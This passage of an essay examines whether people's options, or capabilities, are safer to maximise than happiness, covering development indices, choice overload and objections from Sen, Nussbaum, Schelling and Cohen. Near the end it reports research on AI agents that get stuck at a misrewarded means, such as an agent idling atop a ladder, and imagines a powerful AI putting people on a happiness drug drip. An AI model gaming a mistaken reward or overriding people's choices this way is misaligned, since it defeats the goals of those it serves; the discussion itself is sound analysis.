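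Briggs therefore proposes to maximise *value-weighted* capabilities. The most obvious way is to give each option a weight and add up the weights. On average, teaching is worth 7 to Jill, engineering 6 and the call centre 3, so a menu of all three scores 16. But three different jobs worth 3 each would score 9, which is more than teaching alone. This method is therefore still open to Sen's objection, because enough poor options outweigh a good one.

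We could instead rank menus by their best option and use the number of options only to break ties. Foster discusses this rule, which ranks both the girls and the cities as Briggs does. However, under this rule the slightest improvement in the best option outweighs the loss of any number of others. If the domineering parents got their daughter into a slightly better medical school, she would count as better off than the girl who was free to choose. If we put the number of options first instead, one more bad option would outweigh any improvement in the best one.

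Fayard and colleagues look for a compromise that avoids both extremes. They ignore any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, such as hopping to work on one leg when you could walk. An adjustable setting in their formula then determines how much the less valuable options count relative to the best ones. But somebody has to choose the setting and list the respects in which options can be better or worse. If the list contained only nourishment, the formula would discard fasting, because eating is more nourishing.

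Briggs would, in theory, weight whole capability sets by how much people value them. Whole sets are the right thing to weight because the value of one option often depends on the others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most capabilities are worth very little to someone with no food. Some options have negative value, such as a husband's ability to beat his wife without punishment. But weighting sets means asking people to compare enormously complex sets, and different people will give different answers.

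### Who decides what the options are worth?

Critics argue that weighting the capabilities turns the approach into one of its rivals. If people's own preferences set the weights, it seems to be a version of the desire theory. If philosophers or officials set them, it is an objective list. And if we weight each capability by how much it adds to life satisfaction, as the economist Erik Schokkaert suggested in 2007, options become a means to satisfaction and we might as well count WELLBYs.

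The Happier Lives Institute staff member who replied to Briggs favoured something like Schokkaert's method. He argued that surveys that follow people for years can identify which capabilities make the most difference to their lives. Briggs answered that such data can at best identify which *functionings* raise a happiness score. The data would show, for example, that people with jobs are more satisfied, but not what the option of working is worth to someone who declines it.

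The charge that value weighting is just preference satisfaction is partly right. Jill may prefer a menu of two careers to a menu of one even if she is certain to teach, so ranking menus by her preferences isn't the same as ranking the jobs she ends up with. But a desire theorist can accept this by counting her wish for a choice as one of the desires that matter. The two views then differ only about people who don't value an option they lack. A woman in the upland village who has never thought of owning land may give that option no weight, which is the problem Briggs hoped to avoid.

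Sen responds by counting what people "have reason to value", which can differ from what they now want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three readings: what people have themselves concluded is valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or public debate, or what is valuable whether they think so or not. On the first reading, the village woman's low expectations still determine the weights. The third makes Sen's view an objective list. The second is the most attractive, but someone has to judge what she would value after reflection or debate that hasn't taken place.

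Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list of capabilities drawn up by theorists and wants communities to choose and weigh them through public discussion. In his 1987 lecture he called the problem of weights "inescapably evaluational". This is fair, because even a measure based only on happiness gives happiness a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. Briggs makes the same point about income.

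In a small project, the people affected can do this themselves. Villagers with a donor's budget to spend could meet and argue about whether a clinic, land titles or a bus to the market would give them the most options. Unlike a survey, a meeting might change what people want, since a woman could learn there that women elsewhere own land. But the men might do all the talking. On the forum where Briggs published his essay, the staff member objected that people in a democratic process are still bad at predicting their feelings, though that matters less if the villagers are deciding what they value.

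Sen has never explained in detail how such discussions should work. They also don't help a charity to choose between countries. If one village gives most weight to schooling and another to safety, the charity can't decide where to spend its money from either village's weights alone. It can use its own weights, but then an outsider is deciding what matters, or it can look for something that both villages value highly.

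### Nussbaum's list

Martha Nussbaum took the second course, on a much larger scale. Her ten central capabilities are:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- living with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum argues that a life without any one of the capabilities on her list would fall short of human dignity, so every country should write them into its constitution. She keeps the list abstract so that each country can interpret it, and she considers it open to revision. She rules out trade-offs because she thinks the capabilities can't be measured on a common scale, so a government can't make up for leaving citizens below the threshold for health by giving them more play.

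This avoids most of the problems of ranking menus. We can find out whether a woman has reached the threshold for bodily health without comparing the millions of lives she could lead. But once everyone has reached the thresholds, a maximiser has nothing left to maximise, and critics say the list leaves too little to democratic debate. Briggs finds the list unattractive and prefers Sen's willingness to "embrace the chaos".

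### What the official indices measure

Sen's approach has had a large influence on official statistics. His 1987 lecture showed why income alone was not enough. In 1984 South Africa's income per head was $2,340 and its life expectancy 54 years, while people in Sri Lanka, with $360 per head, could expect to live to 70. Sen later contributed to the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

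HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

The health score places life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. The education score averages the years of schooling that adults have had, out of 15, and the years that children can expect, out of 18. The income score uses the logarithm of national income per head, on a scale from $100 to $75,000, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score. In the *Human Development Report 2025*, Iceland came first with 0.972 and South Sudan last with 0.388.

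An imaginary country with a life expectancy of 72, an education score of 0.70 and an income of $10,000 per head would score 0.80 for health and about 0.70 for income, giving it an HDI of about 0.73. Doubling its income would raise the index to about 0.77, as would adding nearly eight years of life expectancy. Nobody in the country has agreed to that exchange rate, which follows from the limits and formula the index's designers chose.

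The Multidimensional Poverty Index, from the same UN agency and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, starts with households instead of countries. It has ten indicators in three equally weighted groups:

| Group | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | nutrition, child deaths | 1/6 |
| Education | years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Living standards | cooking fuel, sanitation, water, electricity, housing, possessions | 1/18 |

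People count as poor if their household falls short in indicators that make up at least a third of the total weight. A family with an undernourished child and no electricity, decent toilet or clean fuel reaches exactly a third, so it counts as poor. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of the weighted indicators in which they fall short. If 20% of people are poor and they fall short in half the weighted indicators on average, the index is 0.10. The 2025 edition covered 109 countries with 6.3 billion people and classed about 1.1 billion of them as poor.

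Both indices mostly record what people have achieved, because surveys can't easily observe options that people didn't take. They therefore can't distinguish someone who chooses to fast from someone who has no food. The poverty index also gives everyone in a household the same result, so it can't show whether a wife has fewer options than her husband.

Sen defended using life expectancy as a sign of freedom by arguing that nearly everyone who can live longer does. This argument is good and extends fairly well to clean water and basic schooling. It fails for being a parent, practising a religion or walking around at night, because many people who could do these things choose not to. The official indices therefore work best where people do nearly everything they have the option to do. They provide the least information about unused options, which distinguish Briggs's goal from maximising outcomes.

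Briggs acknowledges that the indices are crude and that countries can't have capabilities, but he still thinks the Human Development Index is better than relying on income or happiness alone. He would rather track several important things separately, without an index, and ask the people affected what they think. He concludes that staying alive and having resources, often money, would be useful in almost any life. He thinks this is a good defence of GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, which both prioritised saving lives and raising incomes.

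Briggs's critic complained that these priorities rest on intuition, but Briggs does have a reason for them: people need money and survival for a very large number of other things. As he accepts, the same reasoning applies to mental health, because depression removes many options at once. A charity trying to expand people's options might therefore fund StrongMinds as well as cash transfers. To decide how much to give each, it would have to compare what a woman can do after recovering from depression with what she can do with more money, and neither index measures that.

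## Are options safer to maximise than happiness?

Even if nobody can measure options well, maximising them might still be safer than maximising happiness. Karnofsky thought maximisation dangerous for anyone who might be maximising the wrong thing. Briggs's answer, in effect, is that people who maximise options can be wrong about what matters and still do little harm, because other people make the choices that depend on it. He argued informally, but we can set out the steps as follows.

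1. People want different things, and their aims will diverge further as they gain more options.
2. Those who try to help people usually know less about what they want than they do themselves.
3. Helpers who maximise one functioning, such as happiness, decide for everyone what matters. If they are wrong, everyone who wants something else suffers for it.
4. Helpers who maximise options leave that decision to each person, and people can ignore the options they don't want.
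5. So a mistake about what matters does less damage when helpers maximise options.

Step 2 is about what people want, so it can be true even if they predict their own feelings badly. A dying patient may know less than his doctor about which drug will relieve his pain, but he knows better than the doctor whether he would put up with more pain to stay alert for his daughter's visit.

Briggs used the two future doctors and the city that is safe at night to argue that unused options are valuable, but both cases also illustrate how options can be safer to maximise. The domineering parents did no obvious harm because they happened to guess their daughter's wishes. If both girls had wanted to be pianists, the one with domineering parents would have lost the career she wanted, while the other would have taken up the piano. A mayor who wanted as many women as possible to walk at night might have to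 pester them to go out, whereas a mayor who wanted them to have the option would only need to make the streets safe. If no woman ever wanted to go out, the city would have wasted some money on lighting and patrols.

### What people can refuse

The argument relies on Briggs's goal not naming one final good and on people being able to decline what they are offered. A goal can have one of these features without the other. Bhutan's index covers many goods, but a government that forced everyone to sleep eight hours a night to raise its score would leave people no choice. StrongMinds pursues one main good, relief from depression, but its clients can decline treatment.

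In ordinary aid, then, much of the safety comes from the right to refuse, which charities that maximise happiness usually respect too. If charities gained the power to compel people, one that cared only about happiness would make therapy compulsory whenever that raised total happiness, but one that maximised options would have a reason not to, because compulsion removes the option of refusing.

Suppose a charity can pay for one of three things for each of three women, and all three things cost the same. The numbers are how much each woman would value each thing.

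| | Therapy | School fees | Pilgrimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Grace | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Ruth | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If the charity gives everyone therapy, the total is 14. If each woman chooses for herself, it is 24. If the charity never thought of pilgrimages and offers only therapy or school fees, Amina takes therapy and the total is 19. The charity's mistake leaves her worse off than if she could have chosen a pilgrimage, but no worse off than if it had given everyone therapy.

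This holds whatever the women want, so the charity doesn't need to know their tastes. Adding an option can't hurt a woman who chooses well, as long as it doesn't change the options she already had, because she can still choose the best of those.

But the guarantee applies only to adding options, and a maximiser with limited resources also replaces some options with others. Suppose the charity runs a night bus that only Ruth uses, to visit her mother. It closes the bus to pay for a sewing course, which it wrongly thinks the women will value more. All three can decline the course, but Ruth still loses the bus.

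Some people can't decline anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions infants and people with advanced dementia, whom we feed and care for without waiting for them to choose it. *Capability Paternalism* (Claassen, 2014) identifies five kinds of case in which a capability theory more or less unavoidably promotes particular functionings instead of the option to achieve them. Somebody else then has to decide what is good for the person, and a mistake does as much damage as it would under any other goal.

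### Money and survival

Briggs's reason for favouring survival and income also makes them safe choices. A donor who doesn't know whether a farmer wants a motorbike, a wedding or a pilgrimage can still be confident that giving the farmer £500 or preventing their death from malaria would help.

Rawls had a similar reason for comparing people by their primary goods. Sen objected in *Equality of What?* (1979), one of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, that this contains an element of "fetishism", because it treats goods as valuable apart from what they do for people. A disabled man with an average income may be unable to get around, although an index of primary goods would show nothing wrong. (A reviewer in the London Review of Books replied that freedom itself was one of Rawls's primary goods, and can hardly be a mere means to freedom. That doesn't help anyone who measures only money.)

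Income is therefore a proxy for options, and it is reliable only if people are equally able to use money to do what they want. Briggs accepts this. He wrote that a poor paraplegic in a remote place would need a larger transfer than an able-bodied neighbour to get to the market.

But *maximising* options doesn't always support the larger transfer. Suppose £1,000 would give the neighbour options worth 10 and the paraplegic man options worth 4, because he would have to spend most of it on transport. A maximiser would give the money to the neighbour. The maximiser would help the paraplegic man only if that added more to the total, for example if one ramp let him leave his house and opened up hundreds of options at once. Sen complained in the same lecture that utilitarians would give a disabled man less income if he got less happiness from each extra pound. He recognised that an index of capabilities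 could be used in the same way, but he proposed *equality* of basic capabilities.

### What an index of options leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a maximiser will push a good left out of its score to the minimum if cutting that good always frees resources and never lowers the score. An index of options leaves out at least three things: whether people use their options, how their choices turn out, and goods that are nobody's option. The theorem applies better to some of these than to others.

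Using an option often takes it away from someone else. A hospital with one spare bed gives each of a thousand healthy villagers the option of a bed, provided that no two of them fall ill at once. An index that counts each villager's options separately would total a thousand whether the hospital had one spare bed or two. A planner who maximised this index would stop at one bed, however many people were likely to need one. The planner could avoid this mistake by measuring what all the villagers could do *together*, but that is much harder to calculate. Even maximising the flawed index wouldn't leave the bed unused, because a sick villager could still decide to take it.

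Maximising people's options would protect them from some of the bad results of their choices. Bankruptcy, addiction and severe depression all remove options, so a planner with this goal would try to prevent them. Mild loneliness, or a dull career that someone chose freely, removes far fewer. The planner would also have little reason to spend money on advice that helped people choose more happily among the options they already had. It would protect happiness only as far as people needed it to keep their options open, and a planner who maximised happiness would treat freedom the same way, protecting only as much as happiness required.

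Value weighting helps here, because a planner who knows that most people regret a certain career can give it a low weight. But two women with the same weighted options would get the same score even if one chose a life she loved and the other a life she hated.

The theorem applies most clearly to goods that are not options for anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a capability theory of environmental justice may struggle to account for the protection of animals, forests and rivers if it draws only on Western philosophy. Clearing a remote forest provides land and timber, which give people more options, and removes only the option of visiting or studying it. The right to refuse does not protect the forest. Nussbaum's list includes living with other species, but that is something people can do, so it protects only as much wildlife as they need to do it.

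Briggs wants good art to exist for its own sake, and wants humans to understand the laws of the universe whether or not that makes anyone happier. Maximising options would give people the chance to paint or study physics, but it wouldn't matter to the maximiser whether anyone did. His measure therefore leaves out things he thinks matter.

These losses would be worse if options were valuable only as a means. Neth points out that the theorem also covers proxies we don't value at all but use because they usually go along with something we do value. If we care only about how lives go, and measure options because people with more of them tend to live better, maximising options could break that connection. Capabilities do look partly like means. For example, most people value being able to read because they want to read something in particular, such as the Bible or a street sign.

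### Holding a means for ever

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what can happen when a maximiser values a means partly for its own sake. They considered artificial agents that learn people's goals by watching what they choose. Suppose Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables but eats them instead of ice cream, only to stay healthy. An assistant watching her may conclude that she likes the taste.

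In the main example, an agent is always in one of three states. At each step it receives a reward and can then move or, except at the end, stay where it is.

| State | True reward per step | Where moving leads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | To the means with probability ε, otherwise nowhere |
| Means | −1 | To the end |
| End | *M* | Back to the ordinary state |

Whatever the agent does at the end, it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose *M* is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. An agent that stays at the means forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

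Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the means a reward of 1, a twentieth of the reward for the end.

| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |

The agent that maximises the mistaken reward will reach the means and stay there. A much smaller mistake would have had the same result, since any reward for the means above about 0.2 (1% of the reward for the end) would trap the agent.

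The trap is possible because the agent has to wait so long in the ordinary state. With a reward of 1 for the means, the agent would do better to keep moving if the wait averaged fewer than 19 steps. Marklund and colleagues conclude that this kind of failure is a danger when the end is very rewarding but can't be reached often, and the means is easy to hold on to but gives less than the average true reward. They prove that, in their example, even slightly mixing up means and ends leads to the worst result if the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach again.

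They also describe an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it had learned to treat the top of the ladder as rewarding, so it stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss capabilities, so applying their result to people's options is an extrapolation. Suppose Amina saves for a pilgrimage by going without things she needs. Her everyday life corresponds to the ordinary state, having the savings to the means, and the pilgrimage to the end. An index that counted her savings every year as the option to travel would be highest if she saved the money and never went.

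Having children also rules out many other ways of living. Someone advising Briggs to keep as many options open as possible might have told him to delay it, perhaps until it was too late.

The mistake could enter an index through the weights. If we ask Amina how much she values having £500 in savings, she will probably think of the pilgrimage, so her answer will include the value of going. A planner who credits her with that value every year she keeps the money will count the pilgrimage many times, even though she never goes. Marklund and colleagues proved that a common way of learning goals from people's choices makes this kind of mistake when people choose with later rewards in mind.

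*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to maximise "empowerment", roughly their control over their environment. In the survival game Crafter, they learned to collect many materials and to dodge or kill enemies, which supports Briggs's view that resources and survival are useful for almost any aim. One learned policy built up empowerment and separate skills then used up some of it, so someone who only wanted as much control as possible would have a reason not to use it.

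### Who decides when to use them?

Briggs could reply that options are also valuable in themselves, so a planner is right to give Amina's savings some credit. But this reply supports only a small credit. Suppose the true reward for having the savings is 0.1 per step instead of −1. Always moving then earns about 0.20 on average, so Amina should still make the pilgrimage when she can. If the true reward is 0.3, staying put is better, and her best life is to keep the money for ever and never go. Few people who value freedom would accept that conclusion. And if the true reward is 0.1 but a planner estimates it as 0.3, the planner will wrongly have her keep the money and never go.

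Briggs's much stronger reply is that Amina decides when to spend her savings. In the three-state example, the same agent maximises the score and chooses when to move, but a planner who maximises *other people's* options doesn't control how they use them. Amina can therefore go on her pilgrimage even if this lowers the planner's index. The trap would arise only if the planner could stop her or persuade her not to go.

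A planner can still influence what happens by choosing whom to help. Suppose Amina would spend £500 on a pilgrimage next month, while Ruth would keep it for ten years. If the planner's index counts unspent savings, giving the money to Amina would raise it for one month, and giving it to Ruth would raise it for ten years. With only £500 to give, the planner would choose Ruth. Amina would then have no money to spend, even though the planner hadn't restricted how she could spend it.

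The planner could avoid this by also counting what people do with their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests looking at achievements as well as capability sets, partly because some options depend on other people's choices. But that gives the planner an interest in which options people take. *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014) argues that capability theorists seem to alternate between emphasising achievements, to avoid fetishism, and emphasising options, to avoid paternalism. The paper holds that they could remove all paternalism only by also valuing freedom regardless of what people are free to do. But a planner who valued only that kind of freedom would have no reason to prefer good options to dreadful ones.

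So options are safer to maximise than happiness in a limited but useful sense. If a charity only adds options, and people can refuse them, it can be badly wrong about what they want without making them much worse off. It is also more likely to discover its mistake, because people won't attend a sewing course they don't want. Neth's advice to stop when things get worse is easier to follow when people are free to complain, vote or leave.

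This protection is weaker against someone who can take options away. A charity that gives Amina £500 can't take away one of her options to provide another, but a government can. If it maximised a weighted index, it might abolish a local election in which few people vote and spend the money on better roads. The index would rise if roads had a high enough weight, even though residents would have lost one of their ways to object.

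## When do more options leave people worse off?

Adding an option can't hurt someone who chooses well if their other options stay the same. Both conditions often fail. People get tired or afraid of regret, and some can't choose at all. A new option can also change what the old ones are worth, even to someone who never takes it, and it can reduce what other people can do.

### The burden of choosing

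More options can make people less likely to buy anything, or less satisfied with what they choose, which psychologists call choice overload. In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in an upmarket grocery store. Shoppers were more likely to stop at a tasting table with 24 jams than at one with six, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who picked a chocolate from 30 were less satisfied with it than people who picked from six.

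The jam result is equivalent to 0.77 standard deviations, a large effect, but other researchers have struggled to repeat it. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.09 (more choice helps slightly) to 0.12. When one of them repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in a German supermarket, the effect was also 0.02. Published studies were more likely than unpublished ones to find overload, so journals may have favoured the surprising result.

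An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In one of the included experiments, people chose from either four chocolates or 16. Having 16 left people with no clear idea of what they wanted worse off by 0.72 standard deviations, but left people who had an ideal chocolate in mind better off by 0.36. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four things that affect overload: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they intend to choose or only browse. Once the analysis allowed for these, the overall effect was statistically significant.

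The two reviews are easier to reconcile if satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a point and then falls. *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) argues that the conflicting results fit this pattern, with a turning point that depends on the person and the task. Someone who is happiest with 20 options will do better with 24 jams than with six, but someone who is happiest with eight will probably do worse. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) argues that the usual experiments are too weak to detect the effect reliably, and finds strong evidence of it with a more powerful test.

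The largest experiment took place on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied messages to 1.6 million customers who had asked a seller about a product without buying it. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, each message showed one to four products, and customers who saw two were the most likely to buy. Purchases fell when messages showed more than two products, and up to 64% of that fall came from people not clicking on anything. But a customer who ignores an advertisement may be no worse off, so this is better evidence about selling than about welfare.

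When a reader raised choice overload, Briggs doubted that the results from shopping studies would replicate. Even if they did, he didn't expect them to apply to the "big" things in life that are most important in the capability approach. He also asked who would get to limit other people's choices, and how.

The best support for Briggs is a survey by Iyengar and three colleagues, including Barry Schwartz, whose book *The Paradox of Choice* (2004) had made overload famous. They asked about 7,400 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States how many options they had, and how many they wanted, when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, people had fewer options than they wanted 51% of the time and more than they wanted 14% of the time. Having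 too few was also linked to greater dissatisfaction. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, Americans complained of overload more than others did, but mostly about products rather than job openings or schools.

People who have never had many options, such as fifty job offers, may be wrong about how much they would like them. But few of the people charities try to help suffer from having too many options, such as too many doctors to choose from. Offering several kinds of help may make people more likely to use it. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment with mental health exercises. People offered a choice of four or 16 exercises were more likely to do one, and more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one.

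Briggs is less convincing about choices between terrible alternatives. For a study published in 2009, Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors had usually made the decision, while in the United States the parents had. The American parents tended to feel worse about what had happened. They had faced only two options, so the number of options was not the problem. Yet in related experiments, people who disliked making such decisions were also reluctant to let someone else make them.

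We can often reduce the burden of choosing without removing any options. The reader who raised the subject with Briggs sometimes likes being told "we're going jogging tonight" instead of being asked what to do. Briggs guessed that this is pleasant only because the reader can refuse. A charity could recommend one programme and let people ask for another. The evidence on overload is therefore a reason not to add options endlessly, but it gives us little reason to stop valuing them.

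### Options that harm people who never take them

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that new options bring new responsibilities. Once I become able to prevent something, doing nothing is a choice that other people can blame me for, and they may press me to choose differently. Suppose a new prenatal test detects a genetic condition. Parents who refuse the test may then have to explain themselves to relatives, doctors or insurers if their child has the condition. They can still have the child, but no longer without having made a decision about it.

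Dworkin thought that choices are often useful, and that being recognised by others as people capable of choosing is valuable in itself. Neither of these benefits requires that we always have more options.

David Velleman extended the argument in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). If I invite you to dinner, you can come or decline, but you can no longer be absent because nobody asked you. Velleman thought a legal right to assisted death would have the same effect on a much larger scale. An old man who needs expensive care doesn't normally have to justify being alive. If he could choose to die at any time, staying alive would become a choice, and his family might expect him to have a reason for it. He might feel obliged to die, even though he would have preferred to live and never have the option.

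Velleman accepted that death may be best for some patients, but he objected to establishing a general right to die. Someone in unbearable pain could lose a great deal if the law denied them the option, so his argument can't settle the question alone. It does show that an option can harm someone who chooses well, since each of the old man's choices is worse than the life he had before.

Defenders of capabilities can draw a good reply from Sen's comparison of fasting with starving. By the same reasoning, living when death is on offer is a different functioning from living when it isn't. The new law adds an option, but it also removes the option of living without having to justify it. If we describe people's options in enough detail, we can count that loss and still value options.

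But the reply weakens Briggs's argument that adding options is safe, which depends on people being able to ignore the options they dislike. If each new option may change the meaning of the others, a charity has to know which changes people would mind, and this is some of the knowledge Briggs hoped it wouldn't need. The problem is minor if the new option is a sewing course, but serious if it is assisted death.

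### Gaining by giving up options

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling collected cases where people do better with fewer options because of how others respond. In one, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that, and shows the seller the contract.

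Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000, and that without the bet they would split the difference.

| | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | $17,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Bet, but the seller insists on the old price | $17,500 | −$2,500, so he refuses | Nothing, because there is no sale |
| Bet, and the seller gives in | $16,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

After the bet, the buyer would rather walk away than pay $17,500. The seller knows this and does better to accept $16,000 than to lose the sale. By making it too costly to pay more, the buyer has gained an extra $1,500.

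We could answer that the buyer benefited from an *extra* option, that of binding himself. Schelling noted that companies have a "right" to be sued, which benefits them because nobody would trust their promises without it. A maximiser of options could therefore count the power to make binding commitments as a valuable capability.

This answer works for the buyer, but it fails if both sides can make such bets. Suppose the buyer binds himself to pay no more than $16,000 at the same moment as the seller binds herself to accept no less than $19,000. There is no sale, and each loses the $2,500 they would have gained without the bets. The additional option left both worse off, although neither was confused or overloaded.

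People can also benefit from lacking an option they never chose to give up. Robbers are less likely to threaten a night cashier who doesn't know the combination to the safe, because the cashier is less useful to them. More importantly, the law in many countries denies voters any reliable way to prove how they voted. If voters could ask for a receipt, an employer could demand to see it, and a worker who declined to get one would seem to be hiding something. Keeping everyone's ballot secret protects people's freedom to vote as they choose, although it prevents them from selling their votes.

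The secret ballot counts against an index that awards points for each extra thing a person is allowed to do, because that index would treat a receipt proving how someone voted as an improvement. It is no argument against valuing options, since someone who cares about options has an excellent reason to support the secret ballot.

### One person's options and another's

*The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, describes ten people in a locked room. Any of them could pick up a heavy key, open the door and leave, but the door will let only one person through before it locks for good. Each person is free to go if nobody else is trying to leave, but nine of the ten will have to stay.

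Cohen used the room to describe workers under capitalism. Nearly any worker might be able to escape wage labour by opening a small shop if few others tried, but there isn't enough trade for all of them. He concluded that workers could be free individually and unfree collectively.

A second room also holds ten people, but its door stays open. Taken one at a time, each person in either room could leave, so an index that adds up individual options gives both rooms the same score. Taken together, the ten people in Cohen's room have only 11 possible outcomes, because either nobody leaves or exactly one person does. Those in the open room have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because each person can leave or stay whatever the others do. The planner who offered a thousand villagers the same hospital bed made the mistake of adding up individual options.

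In other cases, a person has a capability only if enough other people use theirs. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns, 2017) gives the example of measles, against which a child is protected only if enough other parents have their children vaccinated. A planner who made the vaccine available to every family and did nothing more could leave children unprotected because too few families took it.

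Some goods are valuable mainly because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Suppose a town has 20 office jobs and 100 young people who want them, and employers hire whoever has the best qualifications. At first nobody has a degree, and each applicant has a one in five chance. The government then opens a free university. If all 100 attend, each still has a one in five chance, but only after three more years of study. If 99 attend, the one who stays away has no chance. An index of access to education would record 100 new options, but nobody has a noticeably better chance of an office job, and people who hate studying can no longer get one without a degree.

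Real degrees also teach people useful things, and employers may create more jobs when workers are better educated. So the example applies only to the part of a degree's value that comes from being ahead of other applicants. That part can still be large, and no government can increase it for everyone.

Sen had already shown how to detect losses of this kind. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), he discussed Adam Smith's remark that an English labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. As a country gets richer, a poor man may need more goods than before to have the same capability to appear in public without shame. If we count his shirts, he seems to be doing better, even though he can do no more than before.

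Conflicts between people's options therefore count against adding the options up person by person, the most natural method for a maximiser. A more careful maximiser could rank the combinations of lives that everyone could lead together. But in Cohen's room, ten of the 11 outcomes differ only in who gets out. If everyone values leaving equally, those ten have the same total, so the planner needs a principle of fairness to choose between them.

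### Those who cannot choose for themselves

All these cases involve people who can make decisions. Martha Nussbaum holds that governments should normally give adults capabilities and let them decide whether to use them. For children, she accepts functionings as the goal, so a government should make sure that a seven-year-old is healthy and goes to school, whatever the child would prefer.

One of her reasons is that young children can't judge what they would be giving up. Another is that many adult capabilities depend on what people did as children. A girl who chooses at seven never to learn to read will have far fewer options at 20. Compulsory schooling takes away one option now to provide many later, so someone who wanted to maximise options over a whole life could support it too.

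A parent who tried to *maximise* a child's future options would have trouble knowing when to stop. A child has to start training early to have the option of becoming a ballet dancer, and those hours can't go to the violin. Raising a child in a religion makes some later lives easier to choose and others harder, and so does raising a child without one. Nearly everything that makes a childhood rich closes off something else, and a child who sampled forty activities to keep them all available might never become absorbed in any.

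Governments sometimes ask adults to achieve particular functionings as well. Robeyns thinks a generous welfare state can fairly expect people to learn the language they need for work, if most citizens support the arrangement. But it must distinguish people who could learn the language and don't from those who can't.

Some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot choose between ways of living, however much support they get. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum kept the same list of capabilities for them as for everyone else. She wanted guardians to exercise some of those capabilities on their behalf, and accepted functioning as the goal where they could not choose for themselves. Consider a woman who can't speak or plan but who loves music and her father's company. The option of hearing music does nothing for her unless somebody plays it. We can't defend the option on the grounds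 that her tastes might change, because she couldn't act on the change.

Of the objections here, only this one counts against options as an account of what is good for a person, as well as against maximising them. The woman's life can go well or badly depending on what she does and how she feels. Someone who valued only options would have to say that playing her music does her no good unless it gives her more to choose from. Defenders of capabilities avoid this conclusion by valuing functionings too, as Nussbaum does.

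Many animals are in between. A hen can choose whether to go outdoors, but not between whole ways of life. We can learn what she likes by opening the door and watching. Nussbaum argued that humans should act as guardians for animals and judge each one's life by what is characteristic of its species. This leads to conflicts as sharp as the one in Cohen's room, because a tiger can use its ability to hunt only by harming a gazelle. Nussbaum described a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope to attack instead. The keepers have to watch whether the tiger uses the ball and seems content to find out if it is a good substitute.

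## What would a powerful AI do with either goal?

Charities run out of money and governments lose elections, which limits the damage they can do by maximising the wrong thing. Briggs also imagined a maximiser without such limits, a "god-like" AI that reliably maximises whatever its makers choose. If they chose happiness, he expected us all to end up on a drug drip or something equivalent, which he called a nightmare. He thought we would be much better off if they chose value-weighted capabilities, because the AI would then give people options. He didn't claim this would solve the problem of making powerful AI safe.

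His critic from the Happier Lives Institute called the drip very speculative, and doubted that an AI maximising happiness would put people in what they perceived as a nightmare. People on a good enough drip wouldn't find it a nightmare, any more than people in Nozick's machine would. But Briggs was judging the drip before being put on it, and he objected to losing his children, his work and the art that makes him cry, rather than to how the drip would feel.

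The charge of speculation is fairer, because nobody knows what would make people happiest using the fewest resources. It might be good company and interesting work. But an AI maximising happiness would have a reason to take these away if it later discovered a drug that worked better.

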